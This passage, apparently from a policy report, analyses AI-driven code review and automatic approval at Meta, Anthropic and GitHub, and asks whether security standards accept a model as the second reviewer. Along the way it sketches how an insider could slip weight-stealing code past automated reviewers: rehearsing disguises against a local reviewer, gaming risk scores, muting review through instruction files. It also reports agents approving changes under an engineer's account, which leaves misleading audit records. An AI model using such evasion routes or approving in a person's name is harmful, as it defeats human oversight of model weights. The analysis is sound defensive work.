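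The same language model then reviews the code. By default, only changes with a risk score at or below the 5th percentile qualify. This limit is stricter than those for AI-written changes, perhaps because a runbook builds up a record by making many similar changes, while an engineer's changes may vary widely.

A change that passes these checks qualifies for deferred review. The engineer can merge it immediately, and a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't list. If the change meets those too, Meta waives human review completely. The engineer can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

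| Source of the change | Default risk limit | Language model reads the code | Human review of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program approved in advance | none | no | none required |
| AI agent with a runbook on the approved list | safest 50% | yes | optional, during the delay |
| Other AI source | safest 20% | yes | optional, during the delay |
| Engineer, deferred review | safest 5% | yes | required after merging |
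| Engineer, waived review | safest 5%, plus stricter criteria | yes | none required |

Under deferred review, a second person still judges the change but cannot stop it. This may be acceptable for a bug in an internal tool, which engineers can fix when the reviewer finds it, but not for code that leaks model weights.

### The time RADAR saves

When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it could handle 25,000 reviews in a day. After Meta raised a risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the approval rate for eligible changes reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the effect of the new limit is unclear.

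The totals also aren't broken down by type of author. RACER was merging only about 3,000 changes a week, so most of the changes RADAR handled probably came from other bots or engineers. The results may therefore provide little evidence about AI agents that write code from a prompt.

The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review. Meta's median review takes about 2.5 hours, going by the company's trials of AI-suggested fixes, so a 35% cut would save roughly 52 minutes. That is much less than one would expect from removing the human reviewer. Some of the remaining time may come from the delay before merging, and some from changes that RADAR reviewed but passed on to people.

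Adams and colleagues also claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". That can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck takes this to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If Adams and colleagues meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, then RADAR's changes closed 4.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 77%.

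On either reading, RADAR may not have caused the whole difference, because it handles simpler changes, which human reviewers would probably have approved faster than average anyway. Adams and colleagues call their method a "difference in differences style" comparison, which would normally compare how waits changed over time in two groups. But they don't publish the full model, and they present the results as observational estimates.

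### Why the safety rates are not comparable

Changes approved by RADAR were reverted at a third of the rate for other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but RADAR only approves changes that already look safe, so its rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing.

The paper's own example of a risk score shows how large this effect can be. In that example, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Out of 100,000 changes, suppose 100 cause incidents:

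| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident (0.6% ÷ 0.044%). If human review of the other 90,000 had never prevented an incident, a company that merged them without further checks could report an incident rate 13.5 times lower than for the changes people reviewed.

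The example is more favourable than the published tests of the score. When the language model that Abreu and colleagues tested flagged 10% of changes, it caught 42.3% of incidents, so the flagged changes had 6.6 times the incident rate of the rest. When it flagged half of all changes, it caught 88.5% of incidents, so the flagged half had 7.7 times the incident rate of the unflagged half. The unflagged half corresponds to RADAR's 50th percentile.

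7.7 and 13.5 are both smaller than 50, but RADAR selects in other ways too. Many of its changes must be among the safest 20% or 5%, and it excludes whole areas of the codebase and any change that the language model flags as risky. But the comparison group contains some harmless changes that RADAR couldn't accept for other reasons, which makes the gap smaller. These effects could plausibly account for the entire difference, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

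RADAR could have made the changes it approves more dangerous, and the published result would not reveal it. With human review, these changes might have caused incidents at one hundredth of the rate for other changes. In that case, the published rate of one fiftieth would mean that RADAR had doubled the number of incidents from these changes.

Incidents also fell much further than reverts, which fits this explanation. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, so choosing changes with low scores should reduce incidents more than reverts.

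Another problem is that Adams and colleagues calculated both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 that it did not merge. If none of those ever merged, they couldn't have caused an incident. Counting only the changes RADAR merged would raise its incident rate from one fiftieth to about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and its revert rate from a third to just over half. The correction would be smaller if people later merged many of the 203,570, or if the comparison group also includes changes that never merged.

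Adams and colleagues conclude that raising the risk limit to the 50th percentile did not degrade safety. But they give one pair of rates for all 535,290 reviewed changes and don't compare the periods before and after the new limit, so a later rise in incidents could be hidden in the combined rates.

A footnote offers one piece of evidence about what human review would have added. It reports that experts examined every incident, apparently to judge whether a human reviewer would have caught the fault, and found no case where one would have. This evidence is more relevant than the comparison of rates. However, the experts were judging a review that never took place, and the footnote doesn't explain how they decided.

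The risk score may also underestimate the risk of changes that skip human review. Meta trained the published version on changes made between January 2022 and May 2023, when people were supposed to review every change. If reviewers usually caught the serious faults in a certain kind of change, few of those faults would have caused incidents, and the score would rate such changes as safe, though they might be much less safe without review. Meta may have retrained the score since, but the problem remains wherever its training examples went through human review.

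### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would use changes that RADAR rates as safe enough to merge. Meta could randomly send half of them to human reviewers and merge the rest automatically, then count incidents and reverts in both groups. Any large difference would then be due to the missing human review.

Such a trial would have to be very large because incidents are rare. If 0.17% of ordinary changes cause an incident, a fiftieth of that rate is 34 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that lower rate, the trial would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group. At its peak volume, RADAR could supply them in about three months, but people would have to review 700,000 changes that RADAR was supposed to spare them from reviewing. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, so a trial that measured reverts instead could be smaller.

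Meta could also compare changes that score just inside the risk limit with those that score just outside it. The two groups should be almost equally risky, but people review only the second. The comparison would take no extra reviewing time, though it would show the effect of human review only for changes near the limit.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a trial of human review at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, chosen at random, software assigned an additional reviewer and warned the changes' authors if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another expert. They could dismiss the warning if they gave a reason.

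Reviewers in this group left 6.2% more comments, and authors abandoned 13.1% more of their changes. The time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45%, even though the second opinion came from an extra person with other work to do. A strict two-person rule might delay merging more, because authors couldn't dismiss it.

The trial did not measure whether the extra reviewer prevented incidents. One of its main measures of success was the risk score itself, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk limit. Code authors may have made their changes safer, or they may have learned what lowers the score.

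### Code that could expose model weights

The evidence on RADAR comes from Meta's ordinary product and infrastructure code. The system excludes code covered by financial-reporting controls, which have a legal basis, and code that requires additional reviews. Adams and colleagues don't list what falls into the second category. Under the same rule, a laboratory that required an additional review for every change to its weight-handling code would keep that code out of automatic approval. RADAR's safety record therefore does not support removing human review from security-sensitive research code.

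The exclusion only protects code that somebody has marked as sensitive, and a research codebase may have many unmarked places from which a program can access the weights. RADAR's language model also classifies some kinds of edit as safe that could be dangerous in such a codebase. One is adding logging, which records a program's activity. An extra log line is usually harmless in a product, but in a training program, a line that logs the values of the weights would copy them to a file that more people can probably read. The model does check for exposed secrets such as passwords, but it would catch this leak only if it also classified the weights as secret.

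The risk score is no better suited to catching theft. Meta trained it only on incidents that the company noticed and traced to a particular change. A thief could also influence the score, because the published version uses a title and test plan written by the change's author. Meta's review tool has shown authors why a change scored as risky and how to lower its score. That advice can help honest engineers write safer code, but it could also help an insider disguise a theft.

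RADAR also depends on trusting the person who wrote the change, whereas a two-person rule assumes that nobody should be trusted alone. The PyTorch project, which maintains an open-source library that many laboratories use to train models, decided to build its own version of RADAR. Its plan described RADAR as "predicated on trust of the author" and limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned (PyTorch, 2026). The project argued that its version would only remove friction from changes that were already easy to review.

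A laboratory could still use automatic approval to shorten the wait for its sensitive changes. Suppose a team can review ten changes an hour and receives nine. In a simple model with random arrivals and a single queue, the average time in hours from submission to the end of the review is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), or one hour here. If software approves three of the nine, the average for the other six falls to 15 minutes. The real gain would be smaller, since the changes that software can approve are usually the quickest to review. Adams and colleagues hope for this kind of benefit, but they don't report whether people reviewed the remaining changes sooner.

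Automatic approval would work only if the approved code could not reach the model weights, including through shared libraries that run alongside them. PyTorch is such a library in many laboratories. Meta's internal system, RADAR, excludes open-source code, but according to InfoQ, by November 2026 PyTorch's new system, GreenLight, allowed an AI reviewer to approve maintainers' changes.

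## Anthropic's Claude Code team and approval set by risk

Anthropic also moved towards automatic approval in 2026. In March it launched a code reviewer that could not approve changes. By October the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent, was using a classifier to decide whether a change needed two people, one or none. In November the company began offering customers a tool that lets Claude approve changes.

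### A reviewer that left approval to people

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the March product, Code Review, as a response to a review bottleneck. Code output per engineer at Anthropic had grown by 200% in a year, and developers were skimming many changes. The company ran the tool on nearly every change, but approval was "still a human call".

When an author opens a change, Code Review runs several Claude agents on it at the same time, according to Anthropic's documentation. Each agent looks for a different kind of problem and can read the rest of the codebase. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and discards false positives. Code Review merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. It labels bugs that predate the change separately, so the author can see which ones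 are new. By default, findings don't block a merge.

Verification improves precision, but it can lower recall by discarding real bugs. If the agents find 80% of the bugs and verification keeps 90% of those, the author sees 72% of all the bugs.

Before Anthropic began using Code Review, 16% of its code changes received substantive comments. Afterwards 54% did, but that figure presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that colleagues read more carefully or approved changes sooner. Before the tool, human reviewers left 84% of changes without a substantive comment. Many of those changes may have been fine, but Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

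The tool found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but they can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so the tool's precision may be lower than 99%. If engineers marked only one wrong finding in ten, up to 10% of findings could have been wrong.

An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes of it. The tool is cheap compared with a careful human reading, but not compared with a skim. A team that reruns the review after every edit pays each time.

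### The October process

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 15 October 2026) describes a process in which Claude does most of the reading. Before the author submits a change, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced the code. The second agent therefore doesn't inherit the first one's reasoning, although it may share its weaknesses.

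After submission, the change goes through automated tests, a Claude code review and a separate security review. In the code review, some agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A failed test or an open finding from either review blocks the merge. This is stricter than the default in the product Anthropic sells.

A classifier then reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to certain files and folders always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critical commentary on the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the configuration of the automated tests among them. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, but outside these files and folders the classifier can decide that a change needs no human approval.

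Approved changes enter a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the shared code. The team releases a new feature to Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, which is a switch that can turn the feature off quickly. The feature then goes to one group of customers before the rest, while the change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

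Blocking reviews can also trap a change in a loop, since each repair gives the agents new code to criticise. One change went through more than 50 rounds overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Three rounds would take an hour at the product's average of 20 minutes each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. InfoQ's summary also mentions a control that the team says it doesn't yet have, but doesn't name it.

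### When the only human is the author

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author", and with no increase in reverts or incidents. A change could then merge without a second person reviewing it.

The number of people the classifier requires can be misleading because it may include the author, as it can in the approval tool that Anthropic sells.

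| People required | Colleagues who must approve if the author counts | Colleagues who must approve if the author doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 2 |

If the team counts people the same way its product does, a requirement for "one person" would mean that the author must look at their own change, and only the highest tier would satisfy a two-person rule.

For an honest engineer, the process replaces a colleague's review with several automated checks, which may well catch more mistakes. The change matters more when the engineer is dishonest. Under a two-person rule, an engineer who wants to merge malicious code has to get it past a colleague, who might ask what it is for and will remember the conversation. In the lowest tier, the code only has to pass the automated checks.

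An engineer can also rehearse against review software. Claude Code has a command that reviews a change on the author's own machine before anyone else sees it. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) recommends using it to catch bugs early, but a thief could use it to test one disguise after another. If the reviewer caught nine disguises in ten, the thief would need ten attempts on average to find one that passed, and none of them would alert a colleague. Passing the local review wouldn't guarantee passing the shared one, because the local review doesn't read all the instructions that the shared one uses. A laboratory could make rehearsal riskier by logging local reviews and looking for repeated attempts.

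### Whether a human reading is a good test

Wang defends the process by arguing that "did a human read the code?" is an "imprecise proxy" for the better questions of what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, which is more than people can read line by line. Time spent reviewing routine changes also leaves less time for risky ones.

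Anthropic's March figures give this argument some support. If most human approvals came without a substantive comment, removing some of them may lose little.

The team relies instead on evidence from running the code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test. End-to-end tests carry out a whole task, such as buying an item, as a user would. Property tests generate thousands of inputs to try to break a rule, such as that an account balance can never be negative. Differential tests give the same inputs to the old and new versions of a program and compare the results.

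Such tests can find mistakes that a tired reader would miss, and randomly generated inputs don't depend on the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code. But they detect only code that departs from behaviour somebody has specified. If an engineer adds a few lines that copy model weights to another machine, the purchase still goes through, the balance stays positive and the two versions give the same results. A colleague reading the code might notice that those lines don't belong there. The tests are therefore better at replacing a second person who looks for mistakes than one who looks for abuse.

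A colleague who reviews code is an obstacle to an attacker who has stolen one account, even if that colleague only skims. Wang is right to ask which check would catch a problem, but for a stolen account, that check may be a mediocre human reviewer.

paddo accepts the argument about human reading and objects to something else, which is that every reviewer in the process is Claude. Suppose five voters each wrongly reject a real bug 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority rejects it about 6% of the time. If all five share the same blind spot, the figure stays at 20%, and the extra votes add nothing.

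paddo's own records suggest that a different model finds more. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. These numbers are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and Claude decided which findings were real. Some of the bugs also entered the code after Claude's review. And paddo didn't compare the result with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

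According to InfoQ, the team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is common in large projects, but a two-person rule depends on a second person who understands the code. Wang acknowledges that review also spreads this understanding. If people read fewer changes, the team may have more trouble finding a competent reviewer when the classifier flags a change for human review.

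### What a falling revert rate can measure

From June to September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

This is encouraging evidence about ordinary faults, but it doesn't show that the review process caused the improvement. Anthropic released several stronger models during those months, and they may have written better code. Engineers can also handle a fault by turning off a flag or merging a repair, neither of which necessarily counts as a revert. The team also monitors incidents, which should reveal some of the faults handled this way.

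These results also don't show how much sooner authors get approval. The team tracks how long each change waits for a person, but merges could double because of faster writing as well as shorter waits.

Reverts are a much worse measure of protection against malicious changes, because those may go unnoticed. Suppose a team merges 10,000 changes in three months and reverts 200 of them. If an engineer slips in one more that leaks model weights and nobody notices, the team still reverts 200, just as it would have if a reviewer had stopped the leak. Even if the team later found and reverted ten malicious changes, the total would rise only to 210, and chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by about 14 in either direction.

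Incidents have the same weakness. An outage is easy to notice, but a model theft may not be, because the thief has every reason to keep the service running.

The team aims to reduce human review as far as it can without raising reverts or incidents. A reviewer whose main contribution is to deter theft has almost no effect on either number, so the team could cut the review that a two-person rule is meant to protect without noticeably raising either one.

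The team's tests of its reviewer may have a similar gap. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't improve its score. This is a sound way to stop known faults from recurring, but an attack that nobody noticed wouldn't become a test case.

A laboratory could measure the protection more directly by planting harmless imitations of malicious changes and counting how many get through. If the process stopped 60 out of 60 planted attacks, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the process misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind. A real insider might choose a different kind, so the people who design the planted attacks would need to know the system as well as an insider does.

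Rereading merged changes is less efficient because real attacks are rare. If experts read 3,000 randomly chosen changes and found nothing malicious, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and that assumes the experts would recognise an attack.

### A classifier that adds reviewers or removes them

Other companies can now set up a similar process. In September, GitHub began letting administrators authorise its Copilot reviewer to approve changes, although it had earlier insisted that a developer owns the merge. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) notes that this ability is off by default. Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve changes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start the approving agent in a mode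 that only shows what it would decide.

That agent follows a policy file in the customer's repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the agent's documentation, each rule in the file can name paths, set how many people must approve changes to them and specify whether Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on a model's judgement of how risky the change is. When a change matches several rules, the strictest one applies.

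The documentation warns that a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. If the policy requires no human approval, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone looking at it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review by itself.

Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can meet the requirement. A company that relies on this setting to enforce a two-person rule could therefore lose the second person without changing the setting. Anthropic's Claude Code team doesn't let Claude's approval replace the second person's in its own process.

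Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. To compare the two choices, suppose a team has 10,000 changes, ten of them dangerous. A classifier flags 2,000 changes as risky, including eight of the dangerous ones. Each human reviewer catches half of the dangerous changes they read, independently of the other reviewers.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Dangerous changes caught, on average |
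|---|---|---|
| One colleague reads every change | 10,000 | 5 |
| Classifier removes the colleague from unflagged changes | 2,000 | 4 |
| Classifier adds a second colleague to flagged changes | 12,000 | 7 |

Removing reviewers cuts the number of readings by 80% and lets one more dangerous change through, which many product teams would accept. But these figures hold only if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. If an insider made all ten dangerous changes look routine, the team that removes reviewers would catch none, while the team that only adds reviewers would still catch five. Mawer's rule is therefore much safer against deliberate abuse, but it can't shorten the wait for approval, because at least one colleague must still review every change.

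A laboratory can use both approaches in different parts of its code. It can require two people for every change to weight-handling code, and no classifier can lower that number because the strictest rule applies. Elsewhere, it can let the classifier reduce the number of required reviewers.

Mawer also criticises Anthropic's permissive starter policy for not protecting the files that steer a team's agents. An instruction in one of these files can stop Code Review from posting findings for a particular folder. An insider could merge that instruction first, seemingly to reduce noise, and put malicious code in the folder a week later. Claude Code's command for submitting changes does not commit edits to these files, as Osmani explains, but a developer can still commit them by hand. These files therefore need two-person approval, as does the rules file for OpenAI's reviewer.

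### What is public about the main repository

Claude Code has its own repository, separate from the large one that most of Anthropic shares. The shared repository has grown much faster. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic's September figure therefore looks like the busiest day rather than a monthly average, but even 17,000 a day would be nearly seven times the May rate.

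Git, the standard software for storing and sharing code, was no longer adequate. A team of seven replaced it in five months with a system called Scion and also built a review tool called Antique. By mid-July, Antique had almost completely replaced pull requests in the shared repository.

*Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's account which say that research jobs take their code from this repository. The repository's approval rules therefore matter more for model weights than Claude Code's do. Anthropic's risk reports in February and April stated that a human must review code before it enters a shared codebase. In October the company mentioned new ways of "landing large amounts of reviewed code", which could mean review by people, by Claude or by both.

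The volume makes it hard to believe that people read every change closely. Reading 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or more than 800 people reading for six hours each. At May's rate, about 70 people would have been enough. But the growth doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped its rule, because many of the new changes may be tiny or routine, and the February requirement already left out some research code.

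Anthropic also makes heavy use of what it calls adversarial review, in which a model tries to find flaws in work. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that this can be "myopic" and that skilled engineers had to steer Claude away from over-engineering parts of Scion in response to hypothetical concerns. People were clearly involved in the design, but that is different from approving each change.

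The version of Claude Approvals that customers buy can't be the tool that approves changes in the shared repository, because it works only with pull requests on GitHub, which the shared repository no longer uses. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic uses Claude Ship on many of its own pull requests, and gives a documentation fix as an example. A product manager asked an agent whether a fix was already under way, and the agent opened a change to make it. A documentation reviewer approved the change, and it merged the same evening. A documentation fix is very different from a change to code that handles weights. Anthropic could have built a similar classifier into Antique, but the October process for Claude Code is not evidence that it did.

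Keeping Claude Code in a separate repository doesn't fully isolate it from the weights. Anthropic's employees run new versions before customers do, and some of those employees may work on sensitive systems. A malicious change that got through review could act with the access of any engineer who ran it. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights might not stop this, because a colleague would already have approved that engineer's access.

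## Whether written rules let a model be the second reviewer

A company that lets Claude or Copilot give the one approval GitHub requires has replaced the second person without changing the number of approvals. Its compliance with a security standard then depends on whether the standard requires the second party to be a person and, if so, someone other than the author. A standard can also require the two parties to judge the change separately, though few do.

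### Standards that count people

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software on its way from the developer to the user. Its *Source* sets four levels for handling source code. The highest level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch before it merges. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so a model can't be one of the two.

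The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. This wording still ensures that two people are involved when an agent wrote the code. If the agent uploads the change from its own account, two people have to review it, and the engineer who asked for it can be one of them. If the engineer uploads it, only one colleague has to review it.

Under SLSA, a "trusted robot" may receive a permanent exception that lets its changes merge without two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. The exception covers changes the robot makes but doesn't let it act as a reviewer of someone else's change.

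A company might try to apply this exception to a coding agent. The definition requires that nobody can "unilaterally" influence the robot's identity or codebase, but it doesn't mention prompts. An engineer who can't alter an agent's software can still tell it what to write. If the company granted the exception to an agent that takes requests from individual engineers, one person could determine what merges, which the highest level exists to prevent.

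NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has several entries on dual authorisation, which it also calls two-person control. The two most relevant to code are CM-5(4) and AC-3(2), and the organisation chooses what each covers. CM-5(4) applies to changes to selected parts of a system. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, two qualified individuals approve and implement each change, have the skill to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved, and are accountable for it.

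That wording assumes somebody has already approved the purpose of the change. Two people still have to check the result, a task Sottiaux would largely leave to models. The entry doesn't rule out the author as one of the two people.

It also doesn't explicitly say that an "individual" is a human, but a model can hardly be held accountable for a change as an employee can. The catalogue's control on identifying users (IA-2) treats software as a process acting on behalf of a user. On that reading, a review model started by an engineer acts for that engineer and isn't a second party.

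AC-3(2) applies to privileged commands and other actions. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, it requires approval by two authorised individuals. A laboratory could apply it to research scripts that run near model weights but are never merged. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response.

### Payment software and the automated route

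PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card payments. Its requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual code reviews. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding and review techniques. Management must also review and approve the change before release.

The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that a person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A company that fills the management role this way involves three people, one more than a two-person rule requires.

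But the broader requirement, 6.2.3, allows code review to be manual, automated or a combination, as WithPCI also shows. The rule about a separate human reviewer therefore doesn't apply to a company that reviews code only by automated means. The wording doesn't exclude a language model, though the drafters may have been thinking of static analysis. Another requirement, 6.5.1, still calls for documented approval by authorised parties before a change reaches production, but they needn't have read the code.

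A company therefore takes on more duties by adding a human review than by relying on a model alone. It can avoid this odd result with a stricter policy of its own. For instance, Stanford UIT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* requires individuals other than the author to review code changes.

Coding agents also make it harder to say who the "originating code author" is. If the agent is the author, the engineer who requested the change could serve as the independent reviewer. SLSA avoids this problem by counting the people who agree to the change, regardless of who wrote it.

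### Separate duties in financial reporting

Software that calculates a company's revenue can misstate its accounts, so US financial-reporting controls extend to code. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies' management to assess internal controls over financial reporting each year. Outside auditors also examine those controls at larger companies. The law doesn't mention code review or set a number of approvers.

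The relevant principle is separation of duties, which holds that nobody should be able both to commit an error or fraud and to conceal it. In accounting, for example, the employee who authorises a payment shouldn't also record it. In software, companies usually apply the principle by preventing developers from releasing their own changes alone. They also restrict who can access the live system, because a developer with direct access could change it without approval.

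COSO, the control framework that most US companies use for the assessment, allows alternatives where separating duties isn't practical. A company could therefore argue that a model's review, together with tests and logs, can replace a colleague's review. It would have to convince its auditor that the control works and that the developer can't influence the model's review. If the developer can rewrite the model's instructions, the same person effectively holds both duties. Meta didn't make this argument for RADAR, which excludes code subject to these controls.

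### A rule that requires separate confirmation

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is more explicit, though it applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera image against a database, and not to code. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The term "natural persons" excludes software, as well as companies, which the law can treat as persons. The word "separately" adds a condition about judgement that SLSA, NIST and PCI DSS lack. A second official who merely signs below the first has arguably not verified anything separately. However, the article doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, so it is less strict than the arrangement in which reviewers judge the code before seeing any findings.

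A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble says that the system's operator can be one of the two people, that the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and that automatic logs of the two verifications may be enough. The EU or a member state can waive the requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two verifications disproportionate.

Here the software makes the identification and two people check it. For code, the equivalent would be an agent that writes the change and two people who each verify it. If a model also reviewed the change, two people would still have to verify it.

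### How GitHub counts Copilot's approval

GitHub enforces the number of approvals that a repository's administrators set, and its policy on approvals from models changed during 2026. In July, according to its documentation, Copilot still "always" left a comment rather than an approval.

Where administrators have turned on Copilot's approvals, each one counts on GitHub "the same way a teammate's approval would." Administrators can limit these approvals to certain files, and a new edit cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's.

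Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even when approvals are turned off. A colleague who sees that assessment before reading the code may be less inclined to look for problems.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if an engineer asks Copilot to write a change, the engineer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, and somebody else has to approve it. GitHub in effect treats the engineer as an author. This closes the gap that PCI DSS leaves open, but only where GitHub knows who made the request. If another company's agent opens the change from its own account, the engineer who requested it could look like an independent reviewer.

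GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could give full reviews to changes written by its own coding agent. The announcement doesn't mention approvals. If Copilot can also approve those changes, the model's reading of the code would count instead of the engineer's.

Copilot's instructions are a weakness because an author can alter what Copilot looks for in the same change that it is reviewing. Copilot reads the instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new ones before merging them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Approvals reads its approval policy from the repository's default branch, which is safer because an author can't loosen the policy without first merging an edit to it. A company that uses Copilot's approvals can reduce the risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

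Using several models doesn't add a second party either. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reports that Copilot's more thorough reviews now use three models, with another to combine their findings. They may catch more faults than one model would, but GitHub operates all of them and they produce a single review.

### One engineer, a coding agent and a review model

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a change. The agent writes it through the engineer's account, a model reviews it and finds nothing wrong, and the engineer, the only person involved so far, wants to merge. The table gives the total number of people each rule would require, assuming that under PCI DSS different people review the code and approve its release.

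| Rule | People required | Can the review model replace one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA, highest source level | 2 | No |
| NIST CM-5(4), where the organisation applies it | 2 | No, on the most natural reading |
| PCI DSS, manual review | 3, or 2 if the agent counts as the author | No |
| PCI DSS, automated review only | 1 or more, to approve the release | Yes, for the code review |
| US financial-reporting controls | No fixed number | Possibly, if the auditor accepts the control |
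| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), if it applied to code | 2 | No |
| GitHub with one required approval, Copilot's approvals off | 2 | No |
| GitHub with one required approval, Copilot's approvals on | 1 | Yes |

The same change could therefore satisfy GitHub's setting but not SLSA's highest level. A laboratory that has promised two-person review has to show both that GitHub required an approval and that only people could give one.

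### Companies that explain a model's approval to auditors

Many software companies undergo audits under SOC 2, a standard that customers use to judge a supplier's security. Its criterion CC8.1 calls for companies to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, points out that the criterion doesn't prescribe review by two people. The company chooses a control, and the auditor tests whether the company follows it.

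This leaves room for automatic approval. Mirage Security says it lets a model approve low-risk changes and documents the arrangement for its auditors. A person must approve any edit to the rules that define low risk. Otherwise, an author could reclassify a dangerous kind of change as low-risk and have the model approve it.

Mirage's human approval of the rules may cover many later changes. This saves far more waiting than reading each change faster would, but the approver can't see what authors will later submit under the rules, so a malicious change that meets the definition of low risk still has no second reader.

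Stark explains that at the software company Ona, an AI agent reviews every change, approves those that meet all the low-risk criteria and passes the rest to people. An engineer always performs the merge, which Ona treats as the approval event for SOC 2. The auditor can therefore see who merged each change and when, but the merge adds a second person only if the engineer who performs it didn't write or request the change.

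### When an agent approves under a person's name

An auditor who asks for proof of human approval will usually receive GitHub's records, which show which account approved a change. These records can be misleading, as Manji found at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and they used Manji's own GitHub account.

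From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced a rule that someone other than the author must approve every change to the main branch. By 16 October, 263 changes had merged under it, all with the required approval, not counting those from a bot that updates packages. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent acting through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, markers in the change showed that an agent had also worked on the code. GitHub's records showed two people for each of those 57 changes, but possibly neither had read it.

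Manji decided to approve some of these changes and had an agent submit the approvals, but left the decision on others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so the company can't tell how many of the 71 changes lacked a human decision.

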